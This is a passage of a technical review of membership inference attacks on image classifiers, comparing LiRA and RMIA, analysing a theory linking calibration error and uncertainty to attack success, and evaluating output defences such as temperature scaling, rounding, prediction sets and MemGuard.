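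The scale also matters when an attack simply subtracts the expected score from the observed one, as Watson and colleagues' attack does. Suppose shadow models typically give one image a margin of 3 and the target model gives it 10, while they typically give another image −1 and the target model gives it 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the first image's margin is 4.7 standard deviations higher than expected, and the second's is only 0.7 higher, which often happens by chance. But the first image's loss is only 0.05 lower than expected, because its expected loss was already small, while the second's is 0.62 lower. An attack that subtracts losses would therefore rank the second image well above the first.

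Carlini and colleagues tried several scores in their attack. All gave AUCs between 68% and 72%, but at low false-positive rates the attack found many times more members with the best score than with the worst. If the attacker can see the logits, the true class's logit minus the largest other logit works about as well as the margin.

How close margins are to Gaussian depends on the dataset and the network. Brännvall checked this for each image, using about 128 IN and 128 OUT margins. The test used wrongly rejects 5% of truly Gaussian samples. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it rejected a Gaussian fit for about 6% of images. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, it rejected 74% of the IN distributions, many of which had heavy tails. Even so, LiRA found more members with this combination of dataset and network than with any of the other eleven in the study, detecting 66.3%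 of them at a false-positive rate of 1% with 64 shadow models.

Brännvall attributes this to the target's margin usually falling in the middle of the distribution, where a Gaussian fits well. That cannot be the whole reason, since a member like the unusual image above falls far out in the tail of its OUT distribution. But the attack only has to rank such images above the non-members, and it can do that even if the ratios are badly wrong.

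### Which parts of the attack matter

Carlini and colleagues built up the attack one step at a time on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of members it found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The "offline" version uses only shadow models trained without the candidate, while the "online" version also uses shadow models trained with it.

| Step | No comparison with shadow models | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
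| Threshold on the loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separate threshold for each example | n/a | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Margin instead of loss | 0.1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Gaussian likelihood | n/a | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Several altered copies of the image | 0.1% | 7.1% | 8.4% |

The other changes to the attack help only if it compares each example with its own expected confidence. With that comparison, switching to margins more than triples the offline attack's success but hardly improves the online attack, which gains most from the Gaussian step.

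The two-image example suggests why. At this stage, the offline attack subtracts the OUT mean from the target's margin, while the online attack subtracts the midpoint. Suppose the unusual image is a typical member with a margin of 6, and the easy image is a non-member with a margin of 11.5, three standard deviations above its OUT mean. Subtracting the OUT mean gives 7 for the member and 4.5 for the non-member, so the member ranks higher. Subtracting the midpoint gives 3.5 for both. The Gaussian step then multiplies the online scores by 3.11 for the member and 0.89 for the non-member, which gives 10.9 and 3.1, so the member ranks higher here too.

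On this account, the online attack gains mainly from knowing how far apart the IN and OUT means are. Another result from Carlini and colleagues supports this, because it shows that estimating each image's own variance adds little. With 1,024 shadow models, the attack found 8.4% of members when it estimated a separate variance for every image, and 7.9% when it used one shared IN variance and one shared OUT variance.

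In the last step, the attacker also queries mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, because the target trained on such copies as data augmentation, and fits a Gaussian with one dimension per copy. The attack found 5.6% of members with one query per image, 7.5% with two (the image and its mirror image), and 8.4% with 18. Using all 162 possible copies gave no further improvement. The Gaussian treats the copies' margins as independent, but they are probably correlated, so the resulting ratios are likely to overstate the evidence.

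The full attack found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100, while the best earlier attack that Carlini and colleagues tested found 7.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier attack found 2.2%. Average accuracy improved much less. LiRA was right 63.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 82.6% on CIFAR-100, less than five percentage points above the loss threshold in both cases.

### Attacking without training on the candidate

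Online LiRA has to train new models whenever the attacker wants to test a new candidate. The offline version trains all its shadow models in advance, without any candidates, and fits only the OUT distribution. It then computes the probability that a non-member would get a margin at least as high as the target's. This probability is about 0.52 for the easy image and about 0.00000007 for the unusual one. However, the offline attack does not measure whether a high margin is also typical of networks trained on the image.

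Estimates of how much weaker the offline attack is than the online one vary. Carlini and colleagues found that it identified at most 20% fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the same number of shadow models. Brännvall found a similar loss at a rate of 1%, from 26.6% to 21.6% of members on average across the twelve combinations. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2024) reports a larger gap from running the original code on CIFAR-10. The offline attack had an AUC of 55%, compared with 72% online, and found less than half as many members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The paper notes that two earlier papers had also obtained weaker offline results than Carlini and colleagues, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

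Both versions assume that the attacker can imitate the target's training. Carlini and colleagues found that the shadow models' data need not overlap with the target's, as long as it comes from the same source. When the target trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on similar ImageNet photographs, the attack found fewer members. Using the wrong architecture made little difference. For example, using 18-layer or 50-layer shadow models against a publicly available 34-layer residual network lowered the true-positive rate from 5% to 4%. Guessing the wrong data augmentation hurt the attack most.

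### When few shadow models are available

With eight shadow models, LiRA has only four IN and four OUT margins for each image, too few to estimate a variance reliably. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend shared variances with fewer than 64 shadow models, but with very few models the means also become unreliable.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed an attack for this situation, the robust membership inference attack (RMIA). Instead of asking whether the target trained on image x or not, they ask whether it trained on x or on some other image z from the population. Using Bayes' rule, they turn this into a comparison of confidences. For each image, the attacker calculates

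R = target's true-label confidence / average true-label confidence of comparable models.

The attack then compares R(x) with R(z) for many population images z. The membership score of x is the share of these images for which R(x) is at least γ times R(z), where the attacker chooses the constant γ. Zarifzadeh and colleagues usually set γ to 2, but found that the exact value mattered little.

The average should give equal weight to models trained with and without x. An offline attacker has only the second kind, so RMIA guesses what the first kind would return. It assumes that

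IN confidence = a × OUT confidence + (1 − a),

and chooses a by practising on models the attacker already has. For CIFAR-10, a was 0.3. If the average OUT confidence for an unusual image is 0.3, the formula gives an IN confidence of 0.79 and an overall average of 0.545. A target confidence of 0.999 then gives R = 1.83. For an easy image with an OUT confidence of 0.999, R is almost exactly 1.

RMIA needs only one average per image, whereas online LiRA estimates two means and two variances. Confidences also lie between 0 and 1, so a single odd shadow model cannot distort the average much. But RMIA works with saturated scores. For the easy image, R could not exceed 1.0007 even if the target's confidence were 1, so the attack cannot use an exceptionally large margin.

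The table gives some of Zarifzadeh and colleagues' results, with TPR measured at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| Shadow models | Attack | CIFAR-10 AUC | CIFAR-10 TPR | CIFAR-100 AUC | CIFAR-100 TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LiRA, offline | 53.2% | 0.48% | 69.0% | 0.54% |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 68.6% | 1.19% | 87.2% | 2.06% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 67.0% | 1.38% | 87.8% | 3.64% |
| 4 | RMIA, offline | 71.0% | 2.91% | 89.8% | 7.05% |
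| 254 | LiRA, online | 72.0% | 3.39% | 91.5% | 10.85% |
| 254 | RMIA, online | 72.3% | 4.31% | 91.0% | 11.35% |

RMIA's AUC with one shadow model is already close to its AUC with 254, but it keeps finding more members at a very low false-positive rate as shadow models are added. Jebreel and colleagues cite this study for the claim that LiRA is close to random guessing with two shadow models. The claim is fair for the offline attack on CIFAR-10, which had an AUC of 54%, but the online attack reached 64% with two models, and the offline attack reached 72% on CIFAR-100.

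RMIA also worked better on candidates unlike the training data. Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested offline attacks on CIFAR-10 networks, using images from another dataset as the non-members. Even with 127 shadow models, LiRA did little better than guessing, and RMIA's AUC was at least 21 points higher than that of LiRA or a third attack based on shadow models. When the non-members were pure noise, LiRA did much worse than guessing. These results matter if the attacker wants to filter many generated candidates, most of which will be unlike any real training example.

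### A simpler formula, and the choice between attacks

RMIA doesn't need the comparison with population images when γ is 1. The score of x is then the share of population images whose R is no higher than R(x), so a larger R always means an equal or higher score. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) proves that ranking candidates by log R gives the same results as RMIA with the whole population. This saves many queries. In one of Zarifzadeh and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an AUC of only 58.7% with 25 population images and needed thousands to approach its maximum of 69.2%.

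Lassila and colleagues derive log R as an approximation to the best possible attack under certain assumptions about training, and convert it into a probability of membership. If half of all candidates are members, this probability is R/(1 + R). But if half the shadow models were trained on the image and are nearly certain about it, the average confidence across all shadow models is at least about one half. R then cannot exceed about 2, so the probability cannot exceed about two thirds, even for the unusual image that LiRA identifies as an almost certain member. The formula is therefore better for ranking candidates than for estimating their probability of membership.

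Brännvall shows that LiRA and this version of RMIA belong to one family of likelihood-ratio attacks and differ in how many quantities they estimate for each example. Attacks that estimate separate IN and OUT means but share some or all of the variances fall between the two. For all twelve combinations of dataset and network, the simpler attacks generally found more members at low false-positive rates with 8 shadow models, while the more detailed attacks generally found more with 254. In the two cases that Brännvall plots in detail, the order reversed at around 32 to 64 shadow models.

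A compromise is to blend each example's own variance with the shared variance, giving more weight to the example's own as the number of shadow models grows. Brännvall's version raised the average share of members found from 26.6% to 27.2% in the online attack and from 21.6% to 24.6% in the offline attack, with 64 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 1%.

In these studies, RMIA is the better choice with a handful of shadow models, but the results differ with hundreds. Brännvall found LiRA ahead. In their re-evaluation of LiRA, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues conclude the same for more than 128 shadow models, citing a comparison at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found RMIA slightly ahead at 0.01%, though on CIFAR-100 its lead is smaller than the variation between target models. They also set γ to 2, while Brännvall's comparison uses 1. With that many shadow models,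 LiRA seems the safer choice at false-positive rates of 0.1% to 1%, but it is unclear which attack is better at lower rates.

In the same re-evaluation, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeated LiRA with different random seeds and small changes to training, and found that the set of examples it flagged at extremely low false-positive rates changed considerably. The ranking of examples by likelihood ratio was more stable, but the few at the top still varied. A developer who wants to find and protect the most exposed records therefore cannot rely on a single run, even if most of the records it flags really are members.

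## A theory of how overconfidence and uncertainty set the attacker's advantage

LiRA identifies a member reliably when that example's IN and OUT distributions are far apart. Zhu and colleagues modeled the two distributions mathematically to find out what separates them and to bound the attacker's advantage (TPR minus FPR). Their model describes one example at a time and assumes that the attacker has enough shadow models to know both distributions exactly.

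### Three quantities

Suppose a photograph is so blurry that half of all careful labellers would call it a dog and half a cat, and its label in the dataset is "dog". The true probability of this label is 0.5. Aleatoric uncertainty is one minus that probability, so it is also 0.5. It measures how inherently unpredictable the label is, and more training data does not reduce it.

Epistemic uncertainty is the variation between models that comes from training them on different samples. One network might give "dog" a probability of 0.4, and another, trained on a different sample from the same population, might give it 0.7. The attacker doesn't know which sample the target trained on, so this variation obscures the effect of any single photograph. The variation shrinks as training sets grow.

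The third quantity is the relative calibration error,

Δ = (average IN confidence − true probability) / true probability,

where confidence means true-label confidence. If networks that trained on the photograph give "dog" an average probability of 0.6, then Δ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Unlike the calibration errors that Guo and colleagues measured on test images, Δ concerns a single example and only the networks that trained on it.

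### The IN and OUT distributions

Zhu and colleagues assume that a network's list of class probabilities follows a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of positive numbers that sum to one. It has one parameter per class. A class's average probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum means that the lists vary less around their average. The true label's probability then follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the true class's parameter and the sum of the other classes' parameters.

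They define epistemic uncertainty as one divided by the sum of the parameters, and give the IN and OUT distributions the same sum. Writing a for aleatoric and e for epistemic uncertainty, the parameters are

| Distribution | True class | Other classes together |
|---|---|---|
| OUT | (1 − a)/e | a/e |
| IN | (1 + Δ)(1 − a)/e | (1 − (1 + Δ)(1 − a))/e |

In the paper's main example, Δ is 0.2, a is 0.5 and e is 0.25. The OUT parameters are then 2 and 2, and the IN parameters are 2.4 and 1.6. Average confidence is 0.5 without the photograph and 0.6 with it. Both distributions have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so they overlap heavily.

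### Bounding the advantage

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are. D(OUT‖IN) is the average of log(OUT/IN) over draws from the OUT distribution, where OUT and IN stand for the heights of the two curves at the drawn value. An attack reduces the target's confidence to a yes or a no, which cannot increase the divergence. The divergence between the attack's answers on non-members and on members is therefore at most D(OUT‖IN). Likewise, the divergence with members and non-members swapped is at most D(IN‖OUT).

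Pinsker's inequality connects this to the advantage A. Zhu and colleagues use it in the form "the divergence between the answers is at least A²/2". Adding the two directions gives

A² ≤ D(OUT‖IN) + D(IN‖OUT).

For these Beta distributions the right-hand side is 0.4 × (ψ(2.4) − ψ(1.6)). Here 0.4 is the amount by which each parameter changes, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. This comes to 0.4 × (0.653 − 0.126) = 0.211. Its square root is 0.459, so the advantage is at most about 0.46.

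The usual, stronger form of Pinsker's inequality states that the divergence between two distributions is at least half the square of their summed absolute differences. For a yes-or-no answer, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" each differ by A, so the sum is 2A and the divergence is at least 2A². The form with A²/2 is also true but four times weaker, which makes the bound on A twice as large as necessary. With the usual constant, the bound is 0.23.

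The exact advantage in this example is lower still, at 0.18. The best possible attack flags the photograph when the target's confidence exceeds 0.565, which happens for 58% of networks that trained on it and 40% of those that did not. If the threshold is raised until the false-positive rate is 0.1%, the true-positive rate is only 0.56%. The bound is the same at every threshold, so it gives little idea of how weak the attack is at such a low false-positive rate.

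Zhu and colleagues say they wanted bounds that reveal trends, even if the bounds were loose. Changing the constant halves every bound, which leaves the trends the same. However, the published bounds can exceed one, and a bound above one rules nothing out. The table changes one quantity at a time from the main example.

| Setting | Average OUT confidence | Average IN confidence | Published bound | Bound with the usual constant | Largest actual advantage |
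|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Δ doubled to 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty halved to 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Epistemic uncertainty halved to 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

These bounds apply to an attacker who sees only the true label's probability. If the model returns all the probabilities, the published bound for the main example rises to 0.75 with ten classes, and it keeps rising with the number of classes.

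### The predicted directions

The theory predicts that the attacker's advantage grows when Δ rises and shrinks when either kind of uncertainty rises. Each prediction assumes that the other two quantities stay fixed, which limits how far it applies to real training.

Part of the effect of aleatoric uncertainty comes from defining Δ as a relative error. With Δ fixed at 0.2, halving aleatoric uncertainty widens the gap between average IN and OUT confidence from 0.10 to 0.15, and the AUC rises from 62.6% to 77.3%. If the gap stays at 0.10, the AUC rises only to 67.3%.

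Greater aleatoric uncertainty can even help the attacker. A network that memorizes its training labels becomes nearly certain of them, however ambiguous the images are, so Δ is largest for the most ambiguous images. If average IN confidence stays at 0.95, raising aleatoric uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the AUC from 88% to 97%. This fits Carlini and colleagues' finding that images with random labels are the most exposed. However, the theory does not cover most of those images, because it requires the given label to have a true probability of at least one divided by the number of classes. A clear photograph of a cat labelled "truck" does not meet that condition.

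Epistemic uncertainty raises a similar problem. Smaller training sets increase it, which should make attacks weaker, but they also encourage overfitting, which increases Δ. Zhu and colleagues observed the second effect when they trained a network on handwritten digits. They used 2,000 examples of every digit except zero, and mislabelled a fifth of the zeros so that the true probability of their label was 0.8. As they cut the number of zeros from 2,000 to 400, Δ for the zeros rose. Whether less data helps or hurts the attacker depends on which effect is larger. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki trained a network on only 5,000 images and found it much easier to attack than their conventional one, though they also trained it without data augmentation.

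### Simulations and tests on real networks

The simulations matched all three predictions. Zhu and colleagues plotted the attacker's advantage averaged over all false-positive rates, which equals the AUC minus one half. This average rose with Δ and fell with both uncertainties. An attacker who saw every probability did best, followed by one who saw only the true label's probability and then by one who saw only a set of likely labels. The trends were largely the same at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

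However, these simulations use the assumed Dirichlet distributions, so they can't show that real networks behave like the model. They do show that the bounds follow the exact advantage within the model, which is useful because the bounds are loose.

To get evidence about real networks, Zhu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned a pretrained network on 4,000 STL-10 images. They fitted Dirichlet distributions to the outputs for one class, separately for training and test images, and the fitted curves closely matched the observed confidences. But the procedure they describe pools many images, while the theory concerns one image across many networks, so the close match does not establish that Dirichlet distributions fit the variation in the theory. King's College London's summary of the work (2025) also mentions a residual network trained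 on CIFAR-100 but gives no details.

Zhu and colleagues also found that Δ increased when there were more classes, when a subgroup was smaller and when its images differed more from the rest. Earlier researchers had found that attacks are more successful under the same conditions, so the results are consistent with the theory. But Zhu and colleagues ran no attacks on these networks.

The assumption that IN and OUT models have the same epistemic uncertainty looks doubtful for image classifiers. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) splits LiRA's log ratio into two parts. One depends on how much less the models vary once they have trained on the example, and the other on how well the example's label fits the average predictions of the IN and OUT models. The paper derives this split for Gaussian process regression,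 which is simple enough to allow exact formulas, then examines ten image-classification architectures and five versions of the language model GPT-2.

Image classifiers' scores for an image varied less from model to model when the models had trained on it, while training on an example hardly changed the variation among GPT-2 models. A likelihood-ratio attack can use a difference in variation even when the two average scores are equal, because a score far from the average is then more typical of a model that did not train on the example. The theory assumes the same epistemic uncertainty for both distributions, so it probably underestimates how well LiRA works on image classifiers.

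### Extra confidence on members

The most important assumption is that the OUT models' average confidence in an image, which they have not trained on, equals the true probability. All the miscalibration is then assumed to come from having trained on the image. Zhu and colleagues build this in by setting Δ to zero to obtain the OUT distribution. In the table of parameters, average OUT confidence is (1 − a)/e divided by 1/e, or 1 − a, which is the true probability.

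Under this assumption, average OUT confidence can replace the true probability in the formula for Δ. Δ is then the relative gap between IN and OUT confidence, and a larger gap helps the attacker because the attacker is looking for that gap.

Real networks are often overconfident on unseen images too. The two invented models below have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.25, and the true probability of the label is 0.5.

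| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average OUT confidence | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average IN confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Δ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AUC of the best attack | 85% | 58% |

The theory covers only model A. Model B has the same Δ and is much more overconfident on unseen data, but it leaks far less because training on the image barely changes its confidence. If the OUT average were also 0.80, with the same spread, the attacker could do no better than guessing, but the formula would still give a Δ of 0.6.

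The theory does allow for one form of overconfidence on unseen data. Suppose there are two classes, and each network is nearly certain about the blurry photograph, but half of them choose "dog" and half "cat". Average OUT confidence in "dog" is then 0.5, as the theory requires, even though every network is badly overconfident. In the theory, this disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty.

As epistemic uncertainty rises from 0.125 to 0.25 to 0.5 in the main example, the average top confidence of the OUT networks rises from 0.64 to 0.69 to 0.75, although any prediction about this photograph is right only half the time. The AUC falls from 66.5% to 62.6% to 60.0%. So even in this theory, networks that are more overconfident about an unseen image can be harder to attack. The rise in confidence also contradicts Zhu and colleagues' explanation of the effect of epistemic uncertainty, which is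 that it makes predictions less confident.

Much of the apparent conflict over overconfidence comes from using one word for two quantities. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2023) argue that all membership attacks exploit a model's overconfidence on its training examples, and they assume that non-members usually receive lower confidence. Their "overconfidence" therefore includes a gap between members and non-members, as Δ does. Hintersdorf and colleagues claim that overconfidence protects training data, but they mean high confidence on non-members, which narrows the gap. Both effects can occur in the same network.

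High confidence on non-members protects against LiRA in this way only when the confidence is in the correct class. Confidence in a wrong class widens the gap, as with the cat labelled "truck". Dodd and colleagues found that the members with the highest LiRA scores were mostly images on which the target had a low loss and networks that had not trained on them had a high loss.

They also tested which simple statistics predict LiRA's success across their image classifiers. The share of non-members whose loss is higher than that of 99.9% of members explained 94% of the variation in the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The gap between training and test accuracy explained 68%. Jebreel and Sánchez similarly found that LiRA's success closely follows the loss ratio (average test loss divided by average training loss). Both results link leakage to a difference between members and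 non-members, which is consistent with the gap interpretation of Δ.

Researchers still disagree about whether making a model less overconfident protects its training data. Zhu and colleagues describe better calibration as a common safeguard against membership inference, while Hintersdorf and colleagues expect it to expose more training data. Either can be right, depending on which scores change. Lowering model B's OUT average from 0.75 to 0.50 would make its confidence on unseen data correct on average, but if its IN average stayed at 0.80, the model would match model A and the attack's AUC would rise from 58% to 85%. Lowering its IN average to 0.75 instead would leave it just as overconfident on unseen data but make the attack no better than guessing.

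## Rescaling, rounding or hiding the scores

After training a model, a developer can still change the probabilities it returns, for example by rescaling them, rounding them, adding noise or withholding some or all of them. Rescaling offers the least protection, because an attacker who knows about it can rescale the shadow models' scores in the same way.

### Why rescaling leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged

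Suppose a score s has density f_IN(s) over networks that trained on an example and f_OUT(s) over networks that did not. The developer replaces s with t = g(s), where g is a smooth function that never gives two different scores the same value. The attacker applies g to the shadow models' scores too. The density of t is the density of s multiplied by |ds/dt|, which accounts for how much g stretches or squeezes the scale at that point. This factor is the same for both groups of networks, so it cancels:

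(f_IN(s) × |ds/dt|) / (f_OUT(s) × |ds/dt|) = f_IN(s) / f_OUT(s).

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best attack flags the scores with the highest likelihood ratios. The rescaling therefore doesn't change which examples the attack flags, so it finds the same share of members at every false-positive rate.

With two classes, the margin is the difference between the two logits, so temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves it. The table applies this to the unusual image from the LiRA example, assuming only two classes.

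| | Original | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IN mean | 6 | 3 |
| OUT mean | −1 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Target's margin | 6.91 | 3.45 |
| Target's confidence | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Log ratio | 13.7 | 13.7 |

The gap between the means halves and the variance falls to a quarter, so (IN mean − OUT mean)/σ² doubles. The distance from the target's margin to the midpoint halves. These two changes cancel, so the log ratio stays at 13.7.

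An attacker who did not know about the temperature would compare a margin of 3.45 with the original distributions and get a likelihood ratio of about 20 instead of 900,000. A rescaling defence can therefore look effective when the attack used to test it ignores rescaling. An attacker who suspected rescaling could estimate the temperature by comparing the target's scores on known non-members with those of the shadow models.

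Temperature scaling also lowers the average confidence of the networks trained on this image, which lowers Δ, the relative calibration error in Zhu and colleagues' theory. They predict that a smaller Δ weakens the attack, assuming the spread of the scores stays fixed. Temperature scaling changes the spread as well, and in this case the attack works just as well as before.

The argument applies to the true densities, which LiRA only approximates with Gaussians. A developer could choose a function g that makes the Gaussians fit poorly, but an attacker who knows g can undo it before fitting them.

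### Temperature scaling with many classes

With more than two classes, an attacker needs the full list of probabilities to undo temperature scaling. Dividing the logits by T turns each probability p into a number proportional to p^(1/T). Raising the new probabilities to the power T and dividing each result by the sum of the results restores the original probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the cat photograph's probabilities are 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. Their squares are 0.542, 0.027 and 0.010, and dividing these by their sum gives the original 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

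The true-label confidence alone does not determine its value after temperature scaling, which also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. Suppose one image gets the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and another gets 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, with the true class first. At a temperature of 2, the first image's true-label confidence falls to 0.68 and the second's to 0.74. An attacker who sees only the true-label confidence therefore gets a different score after scaling, which may separate members from non-members better or worse than the original.

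At very high temperatures, the confidence in a class is roughly 1/K, where K is the number of classes, plus a small amount proportional to that class's logit minus the average logit. Ranking images by top confidence then ranks them by how far their top logit is above the average. At ordinary temperatures, top confidence depends mainly on the gap between the top logit and the next-highest logits.

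Hintersdorf and colleagues tested a temperature of 10 on their 50-layer residual network that classifies 120 dog breeds. Accuracy stayed at 98.5% on the training images and 59.7% on new ones.

| Attack | AUC before | AUC after | Members flagged before | Members flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 78.2% | 60.8% | 84.5% | 47.4% |
| Top confidence | 78.1% | 69.8% | 84.0% | 65.6% |
| Three highest scores | 78.3% | 79.6% | 85.8% | 85.1% |

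This temperature was far too high to calibrate the network. The calibration error rose from 25% to 51%, all of it from underconfidence, so the average confidence on new images was only about 9%. The top-confidence attack still flagged two thirds of the members, so its threshold must have come from rescaled shadow scores, because a threshold suited to the original scores would have flagged almost nothing.

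The attacks that use only top confidence or entropy got weaker even though they adapted to the temperature, because each reduces the whole list of scores to one number. The attack that uses the top three scores did not get weaker. Hintersdorf and colleagues suspect that temperature scaling leaves the pattern of those scores intact because it is a monotone transformation. It does preserve the order of the classes within each image, but it must have changed how the images rank by top confidence, since otherwise the AUC of the top-confidence attack would have stayed the same.

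More specifically, the ratio between two probabilities at any fixed temperature depends only on the gap between their logits. The top three scores therefore reveal the two gaps between the top three logits, so most of what the attack used before was still available. The slight rise in its AUC may be chance, or the rescaled scores may have revealed a little more about the other 117 classes.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also point out that the distance between the distributions of top confidence for members and non-members, measured in units of confidence, fell from 0.13 to 0.04. This is weak evidence of protection, because squeezing all the scores into a smaller range reduces that distance even when an attacker can separate the two groups just as well as before.

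### Rounding

Rounding merges different scores, so an attacker cannot undo it. Any confidence of at least 0.99995 rounds to 1.0000 at four decimal places, which merges all margins above about 9.9. How much rounding protects an image depends on where its IN and OUT distributions lie.

The table uses the easy and unusual images from the LiRA example, each with a confidence of 0.999. The easy image has an IN mean of 9 and an OUT mean of 7. The attacker knows how the developer rounds the scores.

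| Confidence returned | Possible margins | Likelihood ratio, easy image | Likelihood ratio, unusual image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 6.91 | 0.38 | 900,000 |
| 0.9990 | 6.86 to 6.96 | 0.38 | 900,000 |
| 1.00 | above 5.29 | 1.1 | 50,000 |
| 1.0 | above 2.94 | 1.0 | 230 |
| 1 | above 0 | 1.0 | 4 |

The large ratios are rough because they depend on the Gaussian tails. But even when the model returns only one decimal place, the unusual image looks very much like a member, because few networks trained without it give it a confidence above 0.95. Rounding to a whole number removes most of the evidence.

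Rounding protects better when both IN and OUT confidences are very close to 1. Suppose an image has a mean margin of 16 for IN networks and 11 for OUT networks, with the same standard deviation of 1.5. The exact margin separates them with an AUC of 99%. After rounding to four decimal places, almost all IN networks and about 77% of OUT networks return 1.0000, and the AUC falls to 62%. Scores this high are common, as Ullah and Khojasteh's measurements on CIFAR-10 showed.

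### Calculating the margin near one

Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, as it does during training. An attacker can calculate the margin in two ways that are mathematically identical:

unstable: log p − log(1 − p)

stable: log p − log(sum of the other classes' probabilities).

The unstable form needs only the true-label confidence, p, but it fails when p is near one. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below one are about 0.00000006 apart, so 1 − p can only be a multiple of that amount. The only margins above 15.6 that this form can give are 15.9, 16.6 and infinity.

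The stable form avoids the subtraction. Floating-point numbers store a tiny probability with the same relative precision as a large one, so a total of 0.000000002 for the wrong classes still gives an accurate margin of 20. Carlini and colleagues add a small constant inside each logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, which also limits the calculated margin. The stable form needs the probability of every class, unless the model returns its logits.

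The format of the output therefore matters as much as the number of digits. If a model rounds to four decimal places and returns 1.0000 for the true class and 0.0000 for all the others, neither form can recover the margin. With four significant digits, a wrong class might instead appear as 2.061 × 10^−9, and the stable form works almost perfectly.

### Returning only some of the scores

Many services return only the few most likely classes. *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared attacks that use different parts of the output. The table gives the attacks' average accuracy against four kinds of network trained on CIFAR-100, measured on equal numbers of members and non-members.

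| Output used by the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| All probabilities, sorted | 97.5% |
| Three highest probabilities | 97.4% |
| Predicted label, many queries per image | 94.0% |
| Predicted label, one query per image | 83.8% |

Hiding 97 of the 100 probabilities made almost no difference. These networks were extremely overfitted, with 100% accuracy on their 10,000 training images and about 33% on new ones, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to better models. The top two rows are similar, which agrees with the finding of Hintersdorf and colleagues that lower-ranked scores add little to attacks of this kind. But those attacks apply one rule to every image. A likelihood-ratio attack cannot use the stable margin calculation without the probabilities for all the classes.

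Another option is to return a prediction set, which contains every label whose confidence reaches some threshold q. Conformal prediction, a popular method for quantifying uncertainty, uses separate calibration data to choose q so that the set contains the right label with a desired frequency, such as 90%. A larger set means the model is less certain.

In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, how much a prediction set revealed about the training data depended on the threshold q. The set contains every label when q is near 0 and is usually empty when q is near 1, so it doesn't reveal much in either case. The attack worked best when q was 0.6.

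A set can give little protection, as the blurry photograph from their main example shows. Average confidence in its label is 0.6 for networks that trained on it and 0.5 for the others. With two classes and q at 0.6, the set includes the label for 53% of the networks that trained on the photograph and 35% of those that did not. This gives the attacker an advantage of 0.176, almost the same as the 0.18 available from the exact confidence. Raising q to 0.9 reduces the shares to 7.8% and 2.8%, and the advantage to 0.05.

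A set does make false positives harder to avoid. An attacker who sees the exact confidence can raise the threshold until only one non-member in a thousand passes, but with a set and q at 0.6, this photograph's label passes for 35% of the networks that did not train on it. The set gives little protection to an image like the unusual one, whose label rarely reaches a high confidence unless the network has trained on it.

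Zhu and colleagues also considered random sets, which include a label with a probability that rises smoothly as its confidence passes q. Adding randomness lowered the attacker's advantage, eventually to zero. But at that point each label enters the set with probability one half whatever the image shows, so the set is useless. They assumed the attacker makes only one query. If the model drew a new random set for each query, an attacker could repeat the query and average out much of the randomness.

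Prediction sets can also put the calibration data at risk, because the threshold depends on that data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that this risk remains even if the developer trained the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the result. Adding noise to the threshold can protect the calibration records, but the sets must then be larger to contain the right label as often. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (2026) proposes a method that often gives smaller sets than earlier private methods, with a similar chance of including the right label.

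### MemGuard and confidence masking

MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds noise to the probabilities to cause errors in a classifier that infers membership from them. The noise doesn't change the predicted label, so accuracy stays the same.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, tested a strong version that can change the probabilities in any way that keeps the predicted label the same. They compared a standard attack on the probabilities with the gap attack, which flags every correctly classified example as a member, and with a label-only attack that adds random noise to the input. The datasets in the table had equal numbers of members and non-members.

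| Training data | Gap attack | Probabilities, no defence | Probabilities, MemGuard | Label-only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
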